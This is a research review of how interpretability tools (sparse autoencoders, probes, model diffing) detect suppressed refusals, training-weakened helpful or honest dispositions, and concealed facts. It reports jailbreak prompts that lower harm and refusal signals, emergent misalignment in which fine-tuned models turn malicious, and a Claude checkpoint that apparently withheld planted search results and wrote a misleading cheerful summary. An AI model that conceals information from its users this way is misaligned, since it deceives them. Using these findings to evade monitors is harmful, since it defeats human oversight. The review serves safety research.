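The Matryoshka dictionary has reduced absorption most clearly of any design. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents, in which the first 2,048 have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. If a general latent among the first 2,048 did not fire on "Lily", the smallest dictionary would rebuild the activation for that word badly, even if a later latent covered it.

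With 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 5%, compared with the 49% above. But the dictionary explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer. When Karvonen and colleagues enlarged dictionaries of seven designs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in all of them, but only slightly in the Matryoshka design.

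*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) instead ties specific latents to general ones during training, and reports that its dictionary learns such pairs much better than existing designs do. These changes address only absorption and splitting, so a zero can still have any of the other causes.

### Values below the cutoff

Most positive-only dictionaries set small positive values to zero as well as negative ones. A TopK dictionary that keeps 64 latents per token sets the 65th-largest total to zero, even if the same total would rank in the top 64 on another token. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) notes that this destroys some information, and therefore also trains probes on the totals before the cutoff.

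Partial absorption can also make a weakly active feature read zero. In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, a specific feature was always present at strength 1 while the strength of a general feature varied. The general feature's latent read 0.22 when the feature had strength 1, 0.12 at 0.9 and zero at 0.75. The latent therefore gave the same reading for a feature at three quarters of its usual strength as for an absent one.

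### Concepts in the reconstruction error

Anything in the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, has no latent or label. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware that searches for passwords, written with scrambled letters and mixed capitals. The model refused, and latents related to refusal were active where its answer began. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

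Someone who checked those words for a latent about malware would probably have found nothing, although the network had extracted enough from them to refuse. Ameisen and colleagues expected the dictionary to reconstruct the request poorly because it is very different from typical prompts. This is a serious weakness for safety monitoring, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

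The size of the error is easy to measure. A large error is a reason to distrust every zero on that input, but a small one is less informative because the missing concept may take up only a small part of the activation.

### Wrong labels

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that seems to detect the phrase "living room". It distinguished English sentences containing the phrase from those without it with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUROC fell to 0.64 and the latent did not activate on the French phrase itself, so a more accurate label would mention English.

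Another latent identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it, and anyone using it to monitor for researchers would have wrongly taken a zero to mean that researchers were absent.

The usual test of labels is poor at catching mistakes like the first one. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, a language model labels a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the label to predict which texts in a new set also activate it. The new set contains other activating texts and some random ones. Random texts would seldom include a French living room, so a latent can get a high score while missing every such case.

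### What a zero is worth

*Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. If latents met that definition, a zero would settle the question. For a latent that misses some cases, its value as evidence depends on the miss rate $m$, the share of true cases in which the latent reads zero. If $p$ is the probability of the concept before anyone looks at the latent, and the latent is never active without the concept, then

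$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{zero}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$$

Suppose a latent is active on 60% of inputs that contain a concept, so $m$ is 0.4. If 500 of 1,000 inputs contain the concept, the latent reads zero on 200 of those and on all 500 inputs without it. The concept is therefore present in 200 of the 700 inputs where the latent reads zero, or about 29%. The table shows other illustrative cases.

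| Miss rate | Starting from a 50% suspicion | Starting from a 1% suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| 40% | 29% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 47% | 0.9% |

The 0.4% is low mostly because the starting probability was low. If the miss rate is unknown, a zero could do anything from making the concept's absence nearly certain to barely changing its probability.

Checking a second latent helps only if it misses different cases. Two latents that each miss 40% of cases independently would both miss 16%, so zeros on both would lower a 50% probability that the concept is present to about 14%. If both fail on the same scrambled prompts, the probability stays at the 29% left by the first zero. An average miss rate can also mislead about a particular input. Latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S, but its zero on "short" is no evidence about the first letter.

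### Dictionaries compared with probes

Measuring a feature's miss rate requires inputs labeled for the concept. The same labels can train a probe, which usually detects the concept better than the feature does. Chanin and colleagues found that no dictionary's first-letter latents matched an ordinary probe in overall accuracy.

Kantamneni and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 113 classification tasks, such as identifying an athlete's sport. For each task, they trained a dictionary probe on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They then added this probe to a set of five standard methods and chose whichever method did best on validation data. The dictionary probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Adding it also didn't help on average when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled,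 and the dictionary probe often did worse than a standard probe when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

Results on deception are similar. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on Gemma 2 27B's activations with probes on dictionary latents from the same layer, and found no clear improvement from the latents. The main exception was a setting with pressure to cause harm, where latents improved some of the probes. Both studies used labelled examples to combine many latents, which should be easier than relying on one latent and its label.

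A known miss rate can still be high. The truth probe for Qwen3-32B missed about half of the true statements at a 1% false-alarm rate, so a negative result would lower the probability that a statement is true only from 50% to about 34%. A measured miss rate also applies only to inputs like the labelled ones, and labels are much harder to get for deception than for spelling. A commenter in the discussion of *A is for Absorption* pointed out that researchers lack strong ground truth about when a deception latent should be active.

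## Can interpretability tools detect a suppressed refusal?

Interpretability tools can often detect a suppressed refusal by measuring both how harmful the model represents a request to be and how strongly it tends to refuse. Language models trained as assistants seem to represent these separately, so a strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal indicates that an expected refusal is missing. The comparison fails if the model doesn't represent the request as harmful, which happens with some prompts that get past refusal training.

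### From specific dangers to a refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" latents make it decline by default, but it refuses a harmful request only when something triggers the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues traced its refusal to write an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model will write an advertisement for either substance alone.

Researchers found two connected groups of latents involved in Claude's refusals more generally. Latents in the first group respond to particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, and are active mostly in ordinary text. They increase the activation of the second group, whose latents respond to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a conversation with an assistant. These general latents then activate refusal latents deeper in the network. Dictionaries trained only on general text had very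 few refusal latents, which suggests that the model first learns about separate kinds of harm and that later training connects them to refusal.

An earlier paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found that refusal varies along one main direction. That is probably a simplification, because Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen latents, in several loose groups, that consistently influenced refusals across 200 harmful prompts.

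### Separating harm from refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two could represent either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished harm from refusal by using harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. All were plain requests, with no attempt to mislead the model.

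They read the activations at two positions. One is the last token of the user's instruction. The other is the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. At each position, they compared the activation $h$ of an exceptional request with the clusters formed by the two ordinary kinds. One of their measures is a difference of cosine similarities:

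$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Here each $\mu$ stands for the centre of a cluster. A positive score means that the request looks more like a harmful one that the model refused. The exceptions changed sides between the two positions:

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
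| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations therefore group by harm at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. Harm has to be read at exactly the last token of the instruction, because that was the only position Zhao and colleagues checked where the activations grouped by harm in every model.

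They also considered whether the end of the prompt represents harm too and the model had misjudged the exceptions. To test this, they computed a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish them. The researchers instead asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. For a request about making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

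In the online discussion of the work, a reader objected that "No" answers this question rather than refusing it. An author replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, which is to make the model produce words it uses to refuse. In a case from the slides by Zhao and colleagues that fits this reading, adding the refusal direction to a question about making a bomb changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which denies the harm. A weak refusal signal may therefore show only that the model is not about to write a word it uses to refuse.

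### Four combinations of the two signals

With both signals, a monitor can sort requests into four groups:

| | Strong refusal signal | Weak refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong harm signal** | The model recognises the harm and refuses | The model recognises the harm, but the refusal is missing |
| **Weak harm signal** | The model refuses a request it represents as harmless | The request is harmless, or the model has not recognised the harm |

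The refusal signal is weak both for a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, and for a suppressed refusal. The harm signal distinguishes the two cases. Neither signal needs to take a negative value, so a positive-only dictionary could in principle supply both if it has suitable latents.

The mismatch between a strong harm signal and little refusal shows that a refusal is missing, but not that something inhibited it. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, could read harmful intent from the activations of 12 models with an average AUROC of 0.982. Some were base models, in which this mismatch may be normal because no assistant training has connected the harm signal to refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the connection can be missing. When the components responsible for refusal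 were disabled, even a greatly strengthened harm signal produced no refusals. Showing that something inhibited a refusal requires a further step, such as tracing the inputs to the refusal latents.

Even without that step, the mismatch could help developers choose a remedy. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish a model that fails to use an intact harm signal from one whose harm signal has deteriorated. The first needs a better connection between harm and refusal, and the second needs more or better safety data. The paper used a probe trained on other prompts to test which problem its models had, but withdrew the result because the probe was not reliable enough.

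### How well the harm signal works as a detector

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They tested it on prompts that had already got the models to comply. On persuasion prompts, it was right 75% of the time on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content. Zhao and colleagues describe its performance across prompt types as comparable to or better than Llama Guard's, so the persuasion result is probably one of the more favourable comparisons. The harm signal also changed little when they trained models to accept harmful requests.

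Latent Guard doesn't use the refusal signal, and for many purposes it doesn't need to, since the answer shows whether the model refused. Measuring refusal internally is mainly useful for a warning before the answer begins.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a later detector that follows the harm signal from layer to layer instead of reading it once. The paper reports F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms and reach 100 for a perfect detector. On OLMo 2 7B, the detector scored 98.4 on prompts designed to get past refusals, compared with 96.9 for the best guard model. Its average over eight benchmarks was 89.3.

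High scores can be misleading if harmful and harmless test prompts use different words. *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that a direction can rely on such surface cues, and that different kinds of harm don't share a single direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) controlled for wording in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model that doesn't use attention. On prompts matched for wording and sentence structure, a probe given only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, while the best harm probe reached 0.95. So at least in that model, the harm signal contains more than wording. A detector trained on some kinds of harm may still score others low and classify them as harmless.

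### When to read the two signals

A refusal signal can be weak because the monitor reads it too early. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) studied a medical language model with a method that expresses its internal states in words. While the model was reading, a safety concern appeared for 11 of 14 requests that it later refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. The concern also appeared for six harmful requests that the model answered.

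While the model was reading, explicit refusal appeared for only 5 of the 14 refused requests, but it appeared for all 14 once the model was writing. At least six of the 14 therefore showed concern without refusal during reading, although the model went on to refuse them normally, so a mismatch alarm at that stage would have gone off for them too. During writing, refusal appeared for none of the six answered requests, so the signals separated the two groups well, but by then the answer had begun. Both groups are also small.

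Choosing when to take a reading is even harder with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that the chain of thought influences whether a model refuses. In models trained on another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence of the chain of thought could completely determine whether the model refused. A reading taken at the end of the prompt can't include that sentence because the model hasn't written it yet.

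A long chain of thought lets researchers compare the refusal signal with its own earlier value. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track refusal through the reasoning and found that the signal dropped suddenly just before the final answer on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. This is better evidence of suppression than a single weak reading, because the signal was present beforehand and the researchers could identify attention heads that lowered it at the point of the drop.

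### Refusal latents weaken without going silent

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the same separation in the latents of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They selected latents that influenced refusal in seven categories of harm. They used the term "refusal latents" for those that mattered in every category and "harm latents" for the rest. Lowering the harm latents reduced the refusal latents by about half in both models, while lowering random latents reduced them by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This supports the chain from harm to refusal that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

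They then compared disguised harmful requests with openly harmful versions that the models refused. The table shows the latents' activity on the disguised versions as a percentage of their activity on the open versions.

| Model and outcome of the disguised request | Refusal latents | Harm latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, complied | 27% | 51% |
| Gemma, did not comply | 82% | 70% |
| Llama, complied | 60% | 90% |
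| Llama, did not comply | 90% | 95% |

When the model complied, the refusal latents fell much further than the harm latents. The harm latents hardly changed in Llama, which is the mismatch a monitor would look for, but they fell by about half in Gemma. Yeo and colleagues traced the large differences mainly to the final tokens of the chat format, so measuring at the end of the instruction might have picked up more of the harm signal. Their selection may also exaggerate the fall in the harm latents, because they chose every latent from those most closely aligned with the refusal direction, and some of the "harm" latents could partly measure refusal.

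These averages don't show whether any individual latent reached zero. In Llama, the refusal latents kept 60% of their activity while the model complied, so a search for latents with zero activity could miss the suppressed refusal. Measuring the drop in activity also required an open version of the same request, which a monitor wouldn't normally have.

Using a probe doesn't require the second version. Yeo and colleagues trained one on the refusal latents, using openly harmful and harmless requests, and tested it on disguised requests that the models had answered. They counted "harmless" as the correct label because the models had treated these requests as harmless. The probe gave that label to 85% of them in Gemma and 66% in Llama, compared with 52% and 3% for a probe on the full activations.

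That last figure means the probe on Llama's full activations labelled 97% of the disguised requests as harmful. But the probe may tend to label everything as harmful, since these scores cover only harmful requests and a probe on randomly chosen latents in Llama labelled 99% of the disguised ones as harmful. If the full-activation probe does detect harm, combining it with the refusal probe would reveal the mismatch.

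Other studies found no latent that directly marks a missing refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared cases where a model declined a question with cases where it gave a wrong answer. Among 32,768 latents, one promoted "As", the opening word of the model's refusals. No similar latent marked the wrong answers, where the strongest latents concerned topic and phrasing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) selected refusal latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. It found some latents shared across kinds of refusal and others specific to one. The selection left out harmful requests that the model answered, so it identified latents that normally accompany a refusal but not latents that mark a suppressed one.

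### When the harm signal is weak too

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the mismatch approach. It measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three kinds of prompt that had drawn harmful answers. The table summarises the results for Llama.

| Kind of prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
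|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers refusal | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Lowers harm | Negative | Strong | Strong |
| Lowers both | Weak | Weak | Moderate at most |

Before the model answers, the mismatch reveals only prompts that lower the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Prompts that lower only the harm signal look like harmless requests that the model is about to refuse, but the model answers them, so a strong refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. Prompts that lower both signals look like ordinary harmless requests. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* also cites earlier work in which successful prompts made models mistake harmful requests for harmless ones.

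The harm signal often returns once the model starts writing. Lindsey and colleagues saw this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which began to answer a disguised request about a weapon. At the first point where the model could have recognised the request, the two most relevant latents they found reached only about 30% and 10% of their maximum activity on an undisguised version of the request. Soon afterwards, latents for the dangerous request became active on the model's own words, and it refused after one sentence. Activating one of these latents earlier could make the model refuse immediately.

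In Chua and colleagues' results, the refusal signal returned along with the harm signal, even though the model was complying. A monitor that compared only these two signals would therefore group these answers with normal refusals. To tell them apart, it would also have to check the text. The figures may also be optimistic, because the researchers measured each kind of prompt at the token where its signals peaked, which a monitor would not know in advance.

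The results are unclear for prompts that lower both signals. In one passage, Chua and colleagues describe the activations during answers to these prompts as moderately strong and distinct from harmless ones, but in another they describe them as clustered with harmless ones. They call the case where both signals disappear an open problem.

Their remedy, training the models so that harm and refusal signals rise together, has the same limit. In Llama, it reduced the average success rate of four kinds of misleading prompt from 43% to 9%. For the kind that lowers both signals, the rate fell only from 35% to 29%, because the training had little harm signal to connect to refusal.

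## Can they detect that training has weakened a helpful or honest disposition?

Researchers can detect that training has weakened a model's helpful-assistant disposition if they still have the model from before that training. In the best-documented case, OpenAI found a latent whose activity fell in versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious, and restoring that activity almost completely corrected their behaviour. Some kinds of training also make models less honest, but nobody seems to have traced that decline to a particular latent.

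### Subtracting one model from another

Model diffing compares a model before and after training to find out what changed inside it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran both versions of GPT-4o on the same 44 prompts and passed the activations through the same dictionary. For each latent $k$, with value $z_k$, they calculated

$$\Delta_k = \text{mean } z_k(\text{after}) - \text{mean } z_k(\text{before})$$

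They then ranked the latents by this change. A latent can change without affecting behaviour, so they steered the models with the latents at the end of the ranking.

The change in a latent's average activation can be negative even with a positive-only dictionary, just as it can when researchers subtract the decompositions of paired prompts. If a latent averages 0.5 before training and 0.1 afterwards, the change is −0.4. Someone who saw only the trained model would find a weakly active latent and no sign that it had been stronger.

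The dictionary has to stay the same before and after training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) points out that a change in the latents then reflects a change in the model rather than in the dictionary. But a latent that was already zero before training cannot show a decrease.

### The latents that fell most

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly more broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it became malicious on unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Such a model might suggest selling counterfeit goods when asked for a quick way to make money. On Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts, 17.7% of answers were misaligned after training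 on insecure code and 61.5% after training on subtly wrong health advice.

OpenAI researchers first looked at the 1,000 latents, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most. The most influential was a "toxic persona" latent, which activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others concerned sarcasm. The researchers added an appendix about latents whose activation had fallen in August 2025, and gave a fuller account that December in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*.

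The December study examined the 1,000 latents that had fallen most. The researchers added each latent's direction back to the misaligned models at every token, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. Adding back several of these directions restored good behaviour. Of the ten latents with the strongest effect, seven concerned answering questions, explaining things or giving advice. The other three concerned sad news, quotations in official announcements, and legal or financial documents.

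The latent that had fallen furthest was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Steering with it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. The other restoring latents made the models less coherent. On web pages, it responds most to instructional writing. In conversations, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active latent. Increasing its activation made answers clear and practical, and decreasing it made them abstract and whimsical. OpenAI therefore calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

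The size of this latent's fall distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones in every subject tested, which is the most useful result for detection. Some of the aligned models had been fine-tuned on correct advice, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the fall.

### Why OpenAI calls these latents protective

Raising these latents helped restore alignment in the misaligned models, but lowering many of the most effective ones in the original GPT-4o had little effect. This suggests that losing them didn't cause the misalignment. By contrast, raising the toxic persona latent and others like it made the original model malicious, and lowering them improved the misaligned models. OpenAI concluded that the latents that rose drive misalignment, while the ones that fell protect against it.

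How Wang and colleagues selected the latents may explain part of this asymmetry. They chose the falling latents for their ability to repair misaligned models, and a latent chosen for one effect will often look weaker on another. They raise this problem themselves when comparing how well the two groups repair misalignment. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because they chose the rising latents for their ability to misalign the original model, and those latents still worked in reverse.

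The repair also doesn't prove that the fall contributed to the misalignment, because a strong push towards ordinary assistant behaviour might correct a malicious model regardless of what made it malicious. This matters less for monitoring, which only requires the fall to be a reliable sign of misalignment.

### Preventing the changes during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether rises and falls both matter by preventing them while the model trained. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which gave misaligned answers to 40% of their test prompts after training on incorrect financial advice. They first took the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most. Steering tests reduced these to 20. They then trained the original model again with an added penalty:

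$$\sum_{\text{risen}} \max(0,\ z_{\text{now}} - z_{\text{before}})^2 + \sum_{\text{fallen}} \max(0,\ z_{\text{before}} - z_{\text{now}})^2$$

Here $z_{\text{before}}$ is the latent's value in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. If a latent in the second group was 3 in the original, lowering it to 1 gives a penalty of 4, and raising it to 5 gives no penalty.

A moderate penalty reduced misalignment from 40% to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. The same 20 latents also worked when the training data came from other subjects. At one setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six subjects, and the models still learned to give the bad advice in the training data almost as well as before.

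Randomly swapping latents between the two groups made the penalty much less effective, so the direction of each change matters. Penalising only the rises or only the falls also worked less well than penalising both, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu take as evidence that both contribute. This evidence is weaker than the swapping test, because each group alone has fewer latents and they found that smaller sets generally work less well.

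Their results also complicate the idea that falling latents only protect against misalignment. To enter the final set, a latent had to show some ability both to misalign the original model and to repair the misaligned one. Some falling latents passed, so lowering certain latents does cause some misalignment, at least in Llama. The effect could be very small, however, and OpenAI's claim was about many of its best restoring latents, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

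When the researchers chose the 20 latents with the largest changes and skipped the steering tests, the penalty worked only partially, so a large fall by itself is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. When training continued for several more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty, and by then other latents in the same layer could steer the model towards it. Monitoring a fixed list of latents could miss this kind of shift, although training puts less pressure on the model to use other latents when the monitored ones aren't penalised.

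Emergent misalignment is less consistent than these studies suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, the models' internal representations drifted back and forth whether alignment was getting better or worse, so a general measure of how much a model had changed would not have detected worsening alignment.

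### The Assistant Axis

A single direction can also serve as a monitor, with a low value as the warning sign. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer questions as themselves and in up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. They defined the axis as

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{default assistant}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{playing a role})$$

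The projection onto $v$ stayed high in conversations about coding and writing but dropped when simulated users described emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B's projection fell steadily, and the model ended up encouraging a user who wanted to leave the world behind.

To measure the link with harm, the researchers put Qwen 3 32B and the other models into many roles and then asked harmful questions. The lower the projection in the first reply, the more often the model answered the second question harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. A low projection is a much weaker guide to how a model will answer. For example, the "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

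Lu and colleagues also used the axis to correct the models. If the projection falls below a threshold $\tau$, their method raises it to $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v^\top h - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1, $\tau = 5$ and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 5. A projection of 7 stays the same. On prompts that use a persona to draw out harmful answers, applying the formula reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests.

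This monitor needs only one model because it compares a reply with that model's usual range. It detects when a model leaves its default persona during a conversation, but if training had shifted the default itself, a range measured afterwards would treat the new default as normal. Lu and colleagues suggest that future work track a model's position along such directions during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does something similar with seven character traits. It uses 100 to 160 saved versions of each model, with known misalignment scores, to learn which changes in these traits predict misalignment.

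### When a weakened feature looks like a deleted one

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once. Each latent has a single value for a given input but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activation. If one model's direction shrinks to zero, the latent appears to exist only in the other model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this appearance is often false.

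The cause is the usual sparsity penalty, which charges each latent for its value times the combined length of its two directions:

$$f\,(\lVert d_{\text{before}} \rVert + \lVert d_{\text{after}} \rVert)$$

Suppose a concept has strength $s = 3$ in one model and $s = 0.4$ in the other, and its latent has a value of 1. For each model, training sets the length $m$ of the latent's direction to minimise the squared error plus the penalty, $(s - m)^2 + m$. The best length is $s - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative. The first model gets a direction of length 2.5 and the second gets none, even though the second model still has the concept.

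A latent can also look exclusive to one model because the crosscoder uses other latents to represent the same concept in the second model. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most failed a test for these two problems. A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents, without penalizing the length of their decoder vectors, largely avoided both.

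They concentrated on latents that seemed new in the chat model. The latents relevant to a weakened disposition are those that seem to exist only in the earlier model, and they left these mostly unexplored. But the penalty treats the two models alike, so an honesty feature that training reduced from 3 to 0.4 could look deleted. A crosscoder also can't directly show that the trained model activates a feature less often, because both models share the value $f$. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow training causes.

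### Evidence about honesty

None of OpenAI's ten strongest restoring latents has a label about honesty. That study and the Assistant Axis both concern an assistant persona, although "transparent" is among the traits near the assistant end of the axis.

Behavioural tests show that training can make a model less honest. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing 1% of misaligned examples into ordinary training data lowered honesty by more than 20% without any loss of capability. The effect varied a lot between models, and Llama 3.1 8B needed about 30% misaligned examples before it became clearly more deceptive.

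*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes closest to testing whether training weakened an honesty direction. Training on risky financial advice lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on the honesty test MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the trained model with an honesty direction from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another. The old direction therefore still influences honesty, and the paper concludes that the training did not rotate it. However, both scores are far above the original 56.3%, so the steering did more than undo the damage and might have made the original model more honest too. The experiment also does not show that training reduced the model's projection onto the direction.

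Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that truthfulness directions are very similar in base models and their post-trained versions, while refusal directions differ. A direction computed before post-training should therefore measure later changes in truthfulness more reliably than changes in refusal.

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), fine-tuning made a model invent answers to questions it should have said it couldn't answer. The training had weakened its tendency to admit ignorance, but probes could still identify from its activations which questions were beyond its knowledge. The proposed repair finds neurons that matter for honesty but not for the new task, and resets the ones that training changed most to their earlier state. This is diffing applied to the weights, and it also requires the earlier model.

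*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why a falling probe score is not enough to show that honesty has weakened. If a probe is trained only on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the one the model is expected to give, and the probe may have learned to track either. In a yes-or-no task that calls for deception, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the expected answer will score below chance as a truth detector even if the information about truth is intact.

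Comparing two fine-tuned models is also difficult because each training run leaves traces unrelated to honesty. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compared honest and dishonest versions of five models. Removing the general trace of fine-tuning increased the error in telling the honest and dishonest versions apart by 4% to 23%, so part of the apparent difference in honesty overlapped with that trace.

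### Without a trusted earlier model

Model diffing's main limit is that it needs an earlier model without the problem. If honesty was already weak before the training, the latent's activation is low in both models and the change is close to zero. Earlier models can have problems too. For example, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI built without safety training sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users before any training on bad advice.

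Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out this limit and propose a method that needs only one model. They take a prompt that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and estimate how much each latent contributed to the bad answer. For a latent with direction $d$, the estimate is

$$\delta = -(g^\top d)\,\big((a - \bar{a})^\top d\big)$$

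Here $a$ is the activation on the prompt and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g$ shows how changes to the activation would affect the loss, which is higher when the bad answer is less likely. The researchers subtract the same estimate for the good answer. In a model trained on inaccurate health information, the 100 latents with the highest scores included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 with the largest changes in activation.

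The formula can in principle pick out a latent whose activation is too low. Suppose a protective direction makes the bad answer less likely, so that $g^\top d = 2$, and the activation's projection onto it is 3 below average. Then $\delta = -(2)(-3) = 6$, a high positive score. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing looked for latents that promote bad answers, with labels such as "outrage" and "fraudulent", and tested them by lowering them in the misaligned model. To test a protective latent, they would have had to raise it instead.

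The method would also miss a disposition that training had weakened equally on every prompt. If the average $\bar{a}$ comes from the same model, it falls by the same amount as the latent's activation $a$. The difference $a - \bar{a}$ does not change, so the score does not reflect the drop.

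## Can they detect a fact that a model deliberately left out?

Interpretability tools can sometimes detect a fact that a model is concealing, if the fact is active in the network while the model answers. Most tools also depend on someone suspecting what kind of fact is missing. In tests where researchers knew the secret, getting the model to finish a sentence such as "My secret is:" often revealed more than reading its activations.

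An answer can lack a fact for at least three reasons. The model may never have learned the fact, or may have lost it. It may have the fact but treat it as irrelevant, as Claude 3.5 Haiku presumably does when it names Austin without mentioning Texas. Or it may be concealing the fact. The answer can be identical in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires checking whether the activations contain the fact and whether anything in them marks it to be withheld.

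### Planted search results in Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a clear example from a version of the model saved partway through training. The model was being tested by an automated auditor, a language model that plays the user and invents tool results. The system prompt included a web search tool and a note that the user would not see the raw results. When the simulated user asked what the model would most like to look up, the model searched for interpretability research. The auditor returned invented news reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model then wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field, based on what it already knew, and mentioned none of the reports.

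Researchers examined the transcript with a sparse autoencoder of about 3 million latents, trained on the model's middle layer. A latent for prompt injections (text planted in a model's input to take control of it) was active on the search results. A latent for ignoring prompt injections became active just before the answer. It remained active during the answer, when a latent for fake explanations was also active. Another active latent seemed to represent holding back one's true thoughts.

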